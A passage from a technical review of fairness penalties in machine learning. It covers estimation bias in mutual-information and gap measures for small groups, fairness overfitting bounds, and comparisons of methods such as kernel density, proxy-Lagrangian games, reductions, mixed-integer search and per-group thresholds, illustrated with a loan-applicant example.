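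For equal opportunity, $n$ counts only the cases whose true label is positive, so $n is smaller and the bias is larger. About a quarter of people in the Adult data have high incomes, and Monnier and colleagues attribute their slightly weaker results for equal opportunity to this shortage of data.

The bias also affects the earlier comparison of demographic parity (0.0037 nats), equal opportunity (0.0029) and overall accuracy equality (0.0019) on eight subgroups. If these values come from hard decisions on the 11,306 test records, chance accounts for about 0.0003, 0.0012 and 0.0003 of them, respectively. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.0034, 0.0017 and 0.0016, so the model looks hardly any fairer by overall accuracy equality than by equal opportunity.

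### Soft scores reduce the bias

Scores vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so a group's average score is less noisy than its acceptance rate. If $v$ is the variance of the scores and $r$ their mean, the bias becomes

$$\frac{k-1}{2n}\cdot\frac{v}{r(1-r)} .$$

The second factor is at most 1, and equals 1 only if every score is 0 or 1. For the eight loan applicants, the variance is 0.053 and $r(1-r)$ is 0.248, so the factor is 0.22. With scores like these, the bias for 20 groups and a minibatch of 256 falls from 0.037 to 0.008 nats. The reduction is much smaller for an overconfident model, whose scores are close to 0 or 1.

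Because the bias grows with the variance of the scores, a model can lower its average penalty during training by giving people more similar scores, even if the groups already have equal rates. The penalty then discourages informative predictions without making the groups more equal. In this example, with a penalty weight of 10, reducing the factor from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the training objective by 0.074.

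An auditor can subtract $(k-1)/(2n)$ from a value computed from counts of hard decisions. Subtracting it during training has no effect, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

### Missing groups and how to stabilise the estimate

With soft scores, a cell in the table of groups and outcomes is empty only if the minibatch contains nobody from that group. The group's term should then be zero, but simple code computes $0 \times \ln(0/0)$, which is undefined and ruins the training step. Skipping the group prevents the error, but the penalty then has no effect on how the model treats that group in that step. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about 8% of minibatches of 256 and has only two or three members in a typical one.

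Developers have several remedies:

- **Larger minibatches.** The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For 20 groups and hard decisions, it is 0.009 nats with 1,024 people and 0.0003 with the 33,916 records that Monnier and colleagues used as a single batch.
- **Balanced minibatches.** Drawing the same number of people from each group ensures that none is missing. It does not reduce the bias of $(k-1)/(2n)$, but it changes the target to the equal-weight mutual information of Zheng and Li. That version is very noisy in ordinary minibatches. With 1,000 people and a 1% group, its bias is about 0.013 nats, compared with 0.0005 in a balanced minibatch.
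- **Running averages.** The developer can combine each minibatch's group totals with those from earlier ones. If the newest minibatch has a weight of 10% and older weights fall by 10% at each step, the average is about as precise as 19 minibatches. The older totals come from earlier versions of the model, so the estimate lags behind when the parameters change quickly.
- **Smoothing.** Adding five imaginary people with the overall rate to a group of five halves its distance from that rate and cuts its contribution to about a quarter. Real differences shrink just as much as chance ones.

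FERMI, the method of Lowy and colleagues, instead avoids the bias through gradients that are correct on average at any minibatch size.

### The largest gap is overstated too

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of combining group rates into one number, including the largest gap. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. All six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

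The table below shows how large the error can be when 5,000 people are split into equal groups that all have a true rate of 0.8. If we treat the errors in the group rates as normally distributed, the expected largest gap is the standard error times a known constant, which is 3.73 for 20 groups.

| Groups | People per group | Expected largest gap | Expected mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
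| 5 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.09 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.0099 |

Both measures therefore make an attribute with many categories look worse. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model that performs equally well across 15 age groups and 40 languages but appears less fair by language.

Unequal group sizes affect the measured gap in acceptance rates and the measured mutual information differently. Suppose a classifier accepts half of the people in each of two groups, and an auditor samples 10,000 people. The average measured gap is 0.008 if the groups are equal in size and 0.040 if one makes up 1% of the sample. The average measured mutual information is 0.00005 nats in both cases.

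Mutual information is not necessarily more reliable, however, because its true value is also smaller for a small group. If the 1% group's true rate is 0.1 lower, the mutual information is about 0.0002 nats, and chance inflates the measured value by about 25% on average. Chance inflates the measured gap by only about 1%, because positive and negative errors nearly cancel when the true gap is well above the noise. With many groups, the errors no longer cancel, because the largest measured gap tends to come from the groups with the most extreme errors.

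Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the group rates instead, because its bias has an exact formula. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the squared standard errors, which an auditor can estimate and subtract. In the case of 100 groups of 50 people, the measured variance averages 0.0032 although the true variance is zero.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. The usual bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed data and recomputes the measure on each. The observed rates already contain chance errors, and resampling adds more. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups and about 5,000 people.

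| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| equal | unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| unequal | equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| unequal | unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The same problem affects mutual information. For a fair classifier, its average over bootstrap samples is about $(k-1)/n$, twice the ordinary bias.

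The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared acceptance rates by race and by age among people with high incomes. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, but the intervals with both corrections included it.

### Training can hide a gap

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model. A model trained on the same sample used to measure its fairness adapts to that sample, and the fairness penalty can reduce chance differences in the sample without reducing the real ones. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting. They found it on the COMPAS reoffending data, both in ordinary training and with three fairness penalties, especially when training data were scarce. Some penalties made it worse, sometimes doubling the difference between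 the gap on test data and the gap on training data.

They proved limits on the average size of this difference for two groups. Let $W$ be the trained parameters and $V$ the inputs and group labels in the training data. The simplest version of their limit for demographic parity is

$$\sqrt{\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^{2}\right] I(W;V)} ,$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes. Here mutual information measures how much the trained model reveals about its training data, instead of how much a decision reveals about a person's group. The limit assumes independent records and scores between 0 and 1.

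Group imbalance affects the limit through the squared term, which is smallest when the groups are the same size. For 1,000 records and a model that reveals 1 nat of information about them, the limit is 0.09 with two groups of 500, but 1.9 with groups of 10 and 990, which is too high to be informative. Even with equal groups, the limit exceeds 1 once the model reveals about 126 nats, and a neural network can memorise far more than that. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and true label.

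The formula exaggerates the effect of imbalance. It treats all 1,000 records as if each could move the small group's average, but only 10 of them can. If the group sizes are fixed, a standard argument (McDiarmid's inequality) gives a limit of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{n_0}+\tfrac1{n_1}\right) I(W;V)},$$

which is 0.04 for the equal groups and 0.22 for the unequal ones. Fixing the sizes also avoids a weak step in the published proof, which applies Hoeffding's lemma to a limit on the variance, although the lemma requires a limit on the range.

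The "+2" in the formula appears because Laakom and colleagues define the gap using each group's total score divided by its size plus two, which avoids dividing by zero. This can create a gap even when the groups' actual rates are equal. For example, if a classifier accepts half of a group of 2 and half of a group of 98, the adjusted rates are 0.25 and 0.49.

Their tightest limit uses pairs of records, with a coin flip deciding which record in each pair goes into training and which into testing. The limit depends on how much information the difference between two measured gaps gives about one coin flip, and this is at most 0.693 nats. For 1,000 training records in two equal groups, the limit therefore cannot exceed about 0.15, however much the model memorises. With groups of 10 and 990, it can reach 3.1.

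Laakom and colleagues report that this limit consistently captured the true error on the COMPAS and Adult data and correlated strongly with it. But each point in their plots required 1,050 training runs, and the method needs a held-out record for every training record. A developer with that much data can measure the gap directly on the held-out half, so the limits are not a practical way to certify a model, though they help explain why imbalance matters.

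The researchers also tested minibatches in which each group supplied half of the records. The table shows the average gap on test data without and with this balancing.

| Data | Training records | Gap penalty | HSIC penalty | Prejudice remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 2,500 | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS, race | 2,500 | 0.017 → 0.005 | 0.055 → 0.016 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
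| Adult, sex | 20,000 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, race | 20,000 | 0.084 → 0.063 | 0.086 → 0.018 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

With balancing, the prejudice remover, which penalises mutual information, improved about fourfold or more on the Adult data but hardly at all on COMPAS. Balancing also gives the smaller group more influence on the prediction loss and the penalty, so the improvement may not be due to better generalisation.

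The smallest values are suspiciously low. If the test sets had 2,500 records, as the paired design implies, a classifier that accepts half of each group would have an average gap of at least 0.016 by chance alone. A gap of 0.003 is possible only if people's scores barely differ or nearly everyone gets the same decision.

### From training data to the population

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, proved limits for both the gap and mutual information. They assume independent records and a trained model that reveals at most $\kappa$ nats about the inputs and group labels in its training data. For two groups with population shares $p_0$ and $p_1$, the average difference between the training gap and the population gap is at most

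$$\left(\frac1{p_0}+\frac1{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln 2}{2n}} .$$

To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 when $\kappa$ is 10 nats, a developer needs about 34,000 records if the groups are equal in size and 22 million if one group has a 1% share. Zamani and colleagues argue that this dependence on group size is not an artefact, because small groups have noisier averages. But the limit grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the standard error of a fixed model's group rate grows only as $1/\sqrt{p}$. If the model is chosen independently of the data, 10,000 records are enough to bring the standard error for a 1% group down to 0.05, whereas the formula requires 1.4 million.

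Their limit for mutual information is much looser. It first bounds the error in every cell of the table of groups and decisions, then converts the total into an error in entropy. With $k$ groups and yes-or-no decisions, the table has $2k$ cells, and

$$\eta = k\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln 2}{2n}} .$$

If $\eta$ is at most 1/2, the average error in mutual information is at most

$$\eta\ln(k-1)+\eta\ln(2k-1)+3h(\eta),$$

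where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. This form holds where the expression is concave in $\eta$.

In the most favourable case, $\kappa = 0$, the model reveals nothing about the data. Even then, with the 33,916 training records from the Adult experiments, the limit for two groups is 0.12 nats, while the actual bias for a fair classifier is about 0.000015 nats. For 20 groups the limit is 1.1 nats, which exceeds the maximum of 0.693 nats for a yes-or-no decision. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats takes about 11 million records even with two groups. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be conservative when there are many possible outputs, but it is too loose to use even with two outputs.

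The limit on the gap can help a developer choose among finished models. Suppose the developer trains ten models with different penalty weights and picks one using a separate validation set of 10,000 people. The choice carries at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, of information about the validation set. With two equal groups, the gap measured on that set then differs from the population gap by at most 0.049 on average. If the developer looks at the results and trains more models, each round adds to $\kappa$. Zamani and colleagues prove that the amounts from each round can be summed, provided each one measures only the information beyond what earlier rounds revealed.

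A model that reveals little about people's groups can still have a high $\kappa$, because it could memorise the other inputs in its training data. Its measured gap would then be unreliable.

### Penalising only significant gaps

A developer can also exclude from the penalty any gap that chance could explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes one such method, SAFER. It compares each subgroup with everyone else and measures the "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for the gap. The excess is 0.03 if the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, and zero if the interval includes zero.

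In training, SAFER uses a smoothed threshold so that the gap has a gradient. It penalises the part of the gap above a cut-off of $1.96\,|\text{gap}|/\sqrt{\Lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ is the likelihood-ratio statistic introduced earlier. For the earlier gap of 0.2 with a 1% group, the cut-off is 0.098 in a sample of 10,000, so SAFER penalises the gap. In a sample of 1,000, the cut-off is 0.31, so SAFER applies almost no penalty.

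The gradient treats the cut-off as a constant, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by raising the cut-off instead of narrowing the gap. A second term, with a fixed weight of 0.003, applies to all subgroups. If every gap is far below its cut-off, the main penalty has an exponentially small gradient at the parameters that ordinary training would reach, so the penalty barely changes the model.

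The tests used very small subgroups. One version of the Adult data had 4,522 training records split into 228 subgroups, which averaged 20 people each, about five of them with high incomes. In a subgroup with five high-income people and a true rate of one half, an equal-opportunity gap must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

The paper then compared the lowest prediction loss each method achieved while at least halving the average significant excess for equal opportunity. SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets. On Adult, its loss was 0.383, against 0.411 for a penalty on squared gaps. The prejudice remover met that fairness target on only one dataset. This is weak evidence against mutual information, because the prejudice remover used a different model, was designed for demographic parity, and was judged against a target based on SAFER's own measure.

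The significance test itself helped most clearly on German Credit, where almost no gaps were significant. SAFER kept the loss near 0.53 up to a penalty weight of 20. Without the cut-off, the loss rose to about 0.69, the value for a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5. On COMPAS, removing the cut-off made no difference. Much of SAFER's advantage on Adult came from smoothing the threshold, since using raw scores instead raised the loss by about 0.14 at the same level of fairness.

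SAFER does not adjust its cut-off for the number of comparisons. With 228 subgroups and a 5% significance level, a perfectly fair classifier would have about 11 significant gaps by chance. SAFER can also leave a real gap in place if the subgroup is too small to provide enough evidence, a limitation stated in the paper.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes two ways to handle this uncertainty in an audit. An "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, much as SAFER does in training, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and the test uses a 5% level. For a group of 20, the optimist objects only if the model is right about 10 or fewer people, and the pessimist approves only if it is right about at least 17. For a group of 1,000,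 the two cut-offs are about 67.6% and 72.4% accuracy. Under the pessimist's rule, a developer whose model meets the standard has a reason to collect more data on small groups, because more data make approval more likely.

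## Which methods work on the group gaps themselves, and how do they compare?

Several methods reduce the gap without using mutual information. Some smooth the threshold so that the gap has a useful gradient. Others count the actual decisions during training, search exactly over small models, or set a separate threshold for each group after training. A related approach minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the gap. None of these methods offers a guarantee on the actual decisions of a single deep model that runs without each applicant's group as an input.

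### Smoothing the rates with kernel density estimation

Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, replace each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it. Adding up the curves gives a smooth estimate of how a group's scores are distributed, and the area above the threshold $\tau$ estimates the group's acceptance rate:

$$\hat r_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{h}\right).$$

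Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the bandwidth $h$ is the width of each curve. A person exactly at the threshold counts as half an acceptance. The formula is another smooth replacement for the threshold's step, although Cho and colleagues say their method needs no proxy.

For the eight applicants, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives estimated rates of 0.72 and 0.36. The estimated gap of 0.35 is closer to the true gap of 0.5 than the 0.21 difference in average scores is. A bandwidth of 0.01 gives an estimated gap of almost exactly 0.5, but the gradient nearly disappears. The slope of group B's rate with respect to the score of 0.45 falls from 0.88 to about 0.00004.

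Cho and colleagues argue that a rough choice of bandwidth is enough. They drew 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred on the threshold, and the estimated share above it stayed at about 0.51 for bandwidths from 0.001 to 0.1. This is weak evidence, because the distribution is symmetric around the threshold, so smoothing moves equal amounts across it in both directions. They also approximate the normal curve's tail with a simpler formula, which gives 0.30 at the threshold instead of 0.5.

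The penalty adds up the distances between each group's rate and the overall rate. To remove the kink in the absolute value, Cho and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to a cut-off $\delta$ and linear beyond it. In their experiment on synthetic data, $\delta$ was 1. No two rates can differ by more than 1, so the linear part never applied and the penalty was

$$\tfrac12\sum_g (\hat r_g-\hat r)^2 .$$

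This resembles mutual information when the differences are small, so its gradient also shrinks as the rates converge. The kernel penalty differs mainly in that it uses smoothed decisions instead of average scores and weights all groups equally.

With more than two classes, the method counts a person towards a class only if that class's predicted probability exceeds 0.5. Someone with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 therefore counts mostly towards no class, although the model would predict the first.

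Of the methods plotted for the COMPAS data with four groups, this one had the best trade-off between accuracy and the summed gap. On Adult, it performed about as well as the reductions method described below, which took much longer to train. The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS (2020) objected that no theory supported the claim of better performance. They also noted that the experiments did not separate the effect of the penalty from that of a more flexible model, and one asked for a discussion of the prejudice remover. The published version uses the same small neural network for most of the competing methods but still does not test a mutual-information penalty.

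### Averaging the gap over every threshold

Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, in *Metrizing Fairness*, remove the jumps in another way. For two groups, they penalise the squared gap added up over all possible thresholds:

$$\int \big(r_A(\tau)-r_B(\tau)\big)^2\, d\tau .$$

The penalty for the eight applicants is 0.084. Raising group B's score of 0.45 to 0.46 shortens the range of thresholds at which the gap is 0.5 and lengthens the range at which it is 0.25. The penalty falls by 0.002, even though no decision changes at the bank's threshold of 0.5.

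The penalty can be low even when the gap at one threshold is large. In the earlier case with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the penalty is only 0.02.

Rychener and colleagues also derive gradients that are correct on average for random minibatches. To do this, they compare pairs of different people and extend each minibatch until it contains at least two members of each group. With suitable step sizes, training converges to a point where the expected gradient is zero, though that point may not be the best model.

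They compared their penalty with three others on two-group problems. One penalises the covariance between group and prediction, and another uses a transport distance, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The table shows the area under each method's curve of accuracy against unfairness, where a larger area is better.

| Data | Covariance | Kernel density | Transport distance | All thresholds |
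|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.77 | out of memory | 0.84 |

The kernel-density method took about 1.6 to 1.7 times as long to train as the new method on the first three datasets, but slightly less time on Adult. The measure of unfairness was the largest gap at any threshold, which disadvantages the kernel-density method because it targets the gap at only one threshold.

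### Choosing group weights to reduce a smoothed gap

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, smooth the maximum as well as the threshold. If $r_g$ is a group's smoothed rate, their approximation to the largest gap for equal opportunity is

$$\Delta_\rho = \frac1\rho \ln\sum_g e^{\rho r_g} + \frac1\rho \ln\sum_g e^{-\rho r_g}.$$

The first term approximates the highest rate, and the second approximates the negative of the lowest rate. The paper prints a minus sign between the terms, apparently by mistake, since subtracting the second term would approximate the sum of the two rates.

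For rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 and $\rho = 10$, the formula's slopes are 0.70, 0.22 and −0.92, while the exact gap's are 1, 0 and −1. The middle group's rate therefore also receives a gradient, as it does under a mutual-information penalty. A larger $\rho$ brings the formula closer to the true gap but makes the kinks sharper.

Tanji and colleagues do not add this quantity to the prediction loss. Their framework, BADR, uses it to choose how much weight each group's loss receives:

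$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Delta_\rho(\theta_\lambda) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_\lambda \text{ minimises } \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(\theta).$$

The weights $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another. An ordinary fairness penalty can produce a model that could be improved for one group without harming any other. If all the weights are positive, minimising the weighted sum rules this out on the training data.

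Each training step has three parts:

1. Lower the weighted loss by changing the model's parameters.
2. Update an estimate of how the trained model would respond to different weights. This uses second derivatives of the loss.
3. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers the smoothed gap.

Tanji and colleagues prove that the process approaches a point where small changes in the weights no longer help. The proof requires strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. They also found that the smoothed measures often have several local minima.

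The weights may also have too little influence to close the gap. If a model can fit each group independently, for example with separate parameters, every set of positive weights leads to the same model, so BADR cannot change the gap.

In 102 experiments on US census data, BADR lowered a measure of unfairness between similar individuals from 0.343 with equal group weights to 0.295. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 0.763 and 0.764. BADR also gave the best test results on group measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. But the competing methods all chose group weights or trained on a single group, and none used a gap penalty or a mutual-information penalty.

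### Constrained games count the real decisions

Another method sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the gap and adjusts the penalty weight, called a multiplier, during training. After each step, the algorithm measures the gap by counting the decisions. It raises the multiplier if the gap is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the gap is below. This update doesn't need the gradient of the gap with respect to the model's parameters.

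The model's own update does need a gradient. The proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues therefore uses a smooth proxy $\tilde\Delta$ to update the model and the true gap $\Delta$ to update the multiplier $\mu$. In a simple version, each round consists of

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta_\mu(\Delta - \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\big(L + \mu\tilde\Delta\big).$$

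Researchers call this a game because the two updates optimise different objectives. The proxy sets the direction of the push, and the count determines how strong it becomes.

Suppose the bank requires group A's acceptance rate to be at most 0.1 above group B's. The model has a separate constant for each group, $b_A$ and $b_B$, and training changes only these. The proxy is the difference in average scores, and both step sizes are 1.

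In the first round, the true gap is 0.5, so $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.4. The prediction loss has slopes of 0.075 for $b_A$ and −0.031 for $b_B$, and the proxy has slopes of 0.175 and −0.214. The total slopes are

$$0.075 + 0.4\times 0.175 = 0.145, \qquad -0.031 - 0.4\times 0.214 = -0.117 .$$

The step lowers $b_A$ by 0.145 and raises $b_B$ by 0.117. Group B's score of 0.45 rises to 0.479, which still leads to a refusal, and no decision changes. The table shows what happens if the bank takes more steps.

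| Rounds completed | Multiplier | Difference in average scores | Acceptance rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 3/4 and 2/4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 2/4 and 3/4 |

After two rounds, the average scores differ by less than 0.1, but the true gap is 0.25. A multiplier based on average scores would start to fall, while the multiplier based on the count keeps rising. The third round overshoots, leaving group B with the higher rate. A second multiplier, for the limit in the other direction, would then start to rise.

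### Why the result may be a random mixture

Training can keep alternating between a model that favours one group and a model that favours the other. There may be no single model at which both updates stop, because the decisions change in jumps.

A mixture of models avoids this problem. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the models from rounds 2 and 3. Each group's expected acceptance rate is then 0.625, so the expected gap is zero, although each model alone has a gap of 0.25. A mixture's error and group rates are averages of its members' values, so they change smoothly with the mixing probabilities.

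Cotter and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of models nearly meets the true limits on the training data, with an expected loss nearly as low as that of the best model that meets the limits on the proxy. With $m$ limits, the mixture needs at most $m+1$ models. Without convexity, the proof assumes a routine that nearly minimises the model's objective in every round, but gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to do this.

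Two identical applicants may also get different answers because the choice of model is random. The bank must toss the coin separately for each applicant, since a single toss for everyone would leave a gap of 0.25 whichever model came up. Deploying only one of the models avoids the randomness but loses the guarantee.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Alekh Agarwal and others, 2018) uses a similar game without a smooth proxy in the fairness term. It writes demographic parity as one equality constraint per group. Once the multipliers are fixed, the error rate plus the penalty is a sum of separate costs, one per applicant, so the task reduces to ordinary classification with weighted examples.

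For the eight applicants, suppose each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss and a single multiplier of 0.4 applies to the difference between the two groups' rates. Accepting a member of group A then adds a further 0.8 to the loss, and accepting a member of group B subtracts 0.8.

| Applicant | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, repays | yes | 0.2 |
| A, does not repay | no | 1.8 |
| B, repays | yes | 1.8 |
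| B, does not repay | no | 0.2 |

If the multiplier exceeds 0.5, the first label changes to no and the last to yes. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can train on this table. The algorithm then counts the decisions, updates the multipliers and trains a new model. The final mixture combines the models from all the rounds.

A standard result on repeated games implies that halving the permitted error requires at most about four times as many rounds. This assumes the learner finds the best classifier in each round. Most learners instead minimise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so the threshold problem recurs inside the learner.

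Both methods can handle many groups because the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of groups. With 40 subgroups and a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity needs 80 constraints and equalised odds needs 160, according to *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025). The paper's constraints compare each group with everyone else, so two groups can still differ by almost twice the limit.

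### Exact search over small models

Mixed-integer optimisation solves problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, so a solver can treat each decision as a variable that is either 0 or 1, without smoothing. A group's acceptance rate is the sum of its members' decisions divided by the size of the group, so a limit on the gap between groups' rates is a linear constraint.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to intersectional subgroups. The solver starts by searching for an accurate classifier without any fairness constraints. Each time it finds a candidate, a second search looks for a subgroup whose unfairness exceeds the limit. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup, which rules out the candidate, and continues searching.

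One of their census datasets has 12 protected attributes and 56,008,799 possible subgroups, but training added at most 47 constraints on any of the five datasets. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10,000 records at a time, with a limit of four hours for each model and five minutes for each subgroup search.

The number of subgroups overstates how many are protected. Němeček and colleagues multiply each subgroup's difference in false positive rate by the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and truly negative. They limit this product to 0.01 on four of the datasets. A subgroup with fewer than 100 truly negative members among the 10,000 training records cannot exceed this limit, even if the classifier wrongly accepts all of them or none.

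The constraints held almost exactly on the training data. On test data, unfairness was slightly above the limit but mostly below 1.5 times it. GerryFair is an earlier method that trains a classifier in a game against an auditor that looks for unfair subgroups. On the dataset with 56 million subgroups, it was less accurate than the new method and exceeded the limit even in training. When the task was only to find unfair subgroups, the exact approach consistently found more unfair ones than GerryFair did, so a model that passes GerryFair's audit may still be unfair.

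Exact search suits small models such as linear classifiers, short rule lists and decision trees. It does not scale to large neural networks, and a solver that reaches its time limit may not have found the most accurate model.

### Training for the worst-off group

M²FGB, the method of Pereira and colleagues, replaces the gap with the highest group loss. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)L + \lambda \max_g L_g$$

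using gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time. Before each new tree, the algorithm shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses. The tree then fits the gradient of the reweighted loss.

This changes the goal, so the method may leave a large gap if one group's outcomes are harder to predict and it cannot improve that group any further. However, when $\lambda = 1$, the exact solution gives every group a loss no higher than under any model with equal group losses. This is because every group's loss in an equal-loss model is that model's maximum, and no model has a lower maximum group loss than the min-max solution.

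In one test with eight groups of Brazilian students, M²FGB raised the worst group's true positive rate to nearly 0.75 on the training data, while the rate never exceeded 0.5 with ordinary boosting. M²FGB took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary boosting, and two earlier worst-group methods took 11 to 42 times as long.

Pereira and colleagues also compared M²FGB with FairGBM, which limits gaps between groups during boosting, and found that FairGBM did no better on any of four datasets. But the comparison used accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate, which M²FGB targets and FairGBM does not.

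Acceptance rates are harder to handle this way. The loss for this goal treats "yes" as the correct label for every applicant, so accepting everyone minimises it. On a dataset of German credit applicants, M²FGB accepted everyone when fairness had a high weight.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to control the gap is to keep the model unchanged and adjust each group's decision threshold. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed this in 2016 for equal opportunity and equalised odds. For the eight applicants, a threshold of 0.7 for group A and 0.42 for group B accepts exactly the four people who repay, two from each group, so all three fairness criteria hold.

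For demographic parity or equal opportunity, the developer sorts each group's scores and picks the threshold that gives the desired rate. If no threshold gives it exactly, the developer can decide at random for people at the boundary. In the earlier example with groups of two and three people, the bank matches the rates by accepting one person from the smaller group, then accepting one from the larger group and tossing a coin for the next.

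Equalised odds is harder because one threshold has to match two rates. The developer may need to randomise between two thresholds within a group, and may have to make decisions less accurate for the group that the model predicts better.

*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) describes the most accurate classifier under a limit on the acceptance gap. This classifier uses a separate threshold for each group and randomises decisions for cases exactly at the threshold. If the model's probabilities are correct, no other way of using them is more accurate under the same limit. A fully flexible model trained with a mutual-information penalty also ends up with a different threshold for each group, but the penalty weight determines those thresholds only indirectly.

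The main drawback is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, whereas a penalty needs the group only during training. Separate thresholds also treat people with the same score differently because of their group. In US employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. With many subgroups, some thresholds would depend on only a few people.

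### Comparing the methods

No experiment described in this section includes a mutual-information penalty. The *MIFair* comparison does, but its kernel-density models were less accurate than a model that rejects everyone. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) lists kernel-density and mutual-information penalties as earlier ways to address intersectional unfairness, but doesn't rank them. The table therefore compares how the methods work, not how well they perform on the same data.

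| Method | Quantity controlled | Many groups | Deep models | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | dependence between soft scores and group | yes, but small groups count little | yes | none for the decisions | one run per penalty weight |
| Kernel density | smoothed distances from the overall rate | yes, with equal weights | yes | none for the decisions | one run per penalty weight |
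| All-threshold penalty | squared gap over all thresholds | two groups | yes | training converges | one run per penalty weight |
| BADR | smoothed gap, through group weights | tested with up to 36 | outside the proof | training converges for strongly convex losses | needs second derivatives |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | counted gap | one or two multipliers per group | yes, but without the full proof | mixture nearly meets the limits in training | one run, possibly several stored models |
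| Reductions | counted gap | one or two multipliers per group | yes, but slow | the same, if the learner is near-perfect | a new model every round |
| Mixed-integer search | counted gap, weighted by size | millions, but tiny ones go unprotected | no | limits hold in training | up to four hours for 10,000 records |
| Worst-group training (M²FGB) | highest group loss | tested with up to 8 | no, uses trees | no group worse off than under equal losses | 1.7 to 4.1 times ordinary boosting |
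| Group thresholds | counted gap | yes, if every group is large enough | yes | exact on the data used to set them | very low, but needs each applicant's group |

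## What does the penalty cost in accuracy and in other kinds of fairness?

The penalty usually reduces accuracy, because equal treatment of groups conflicts with accurate prediction when true outcomes differ between them. In one set of experiments, halving mutual information lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on synthetic data, but on census data a 23% cut in mutual information lowered it by two points. The penalty can also widen gaps it does not target, and a very strong penalty makes the model useless.

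### Unequal outcome rates make demographic parity costly

In the Adult records that Kamishima and colleagues discussed, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes. A perfect predictor would accept exactly these people, so its acceptance rates would differ by about 19 percentage points, violating demographic parity. It would still satisfy equalised odds, because in both groups it would accept everyone with a high income and nobody else.

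In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro object to demographic parity partly for this reason. They argue that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and that ruling it out can greatly reduce usefulness. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring equal accuracy in both groups still allows the perfect predictor.

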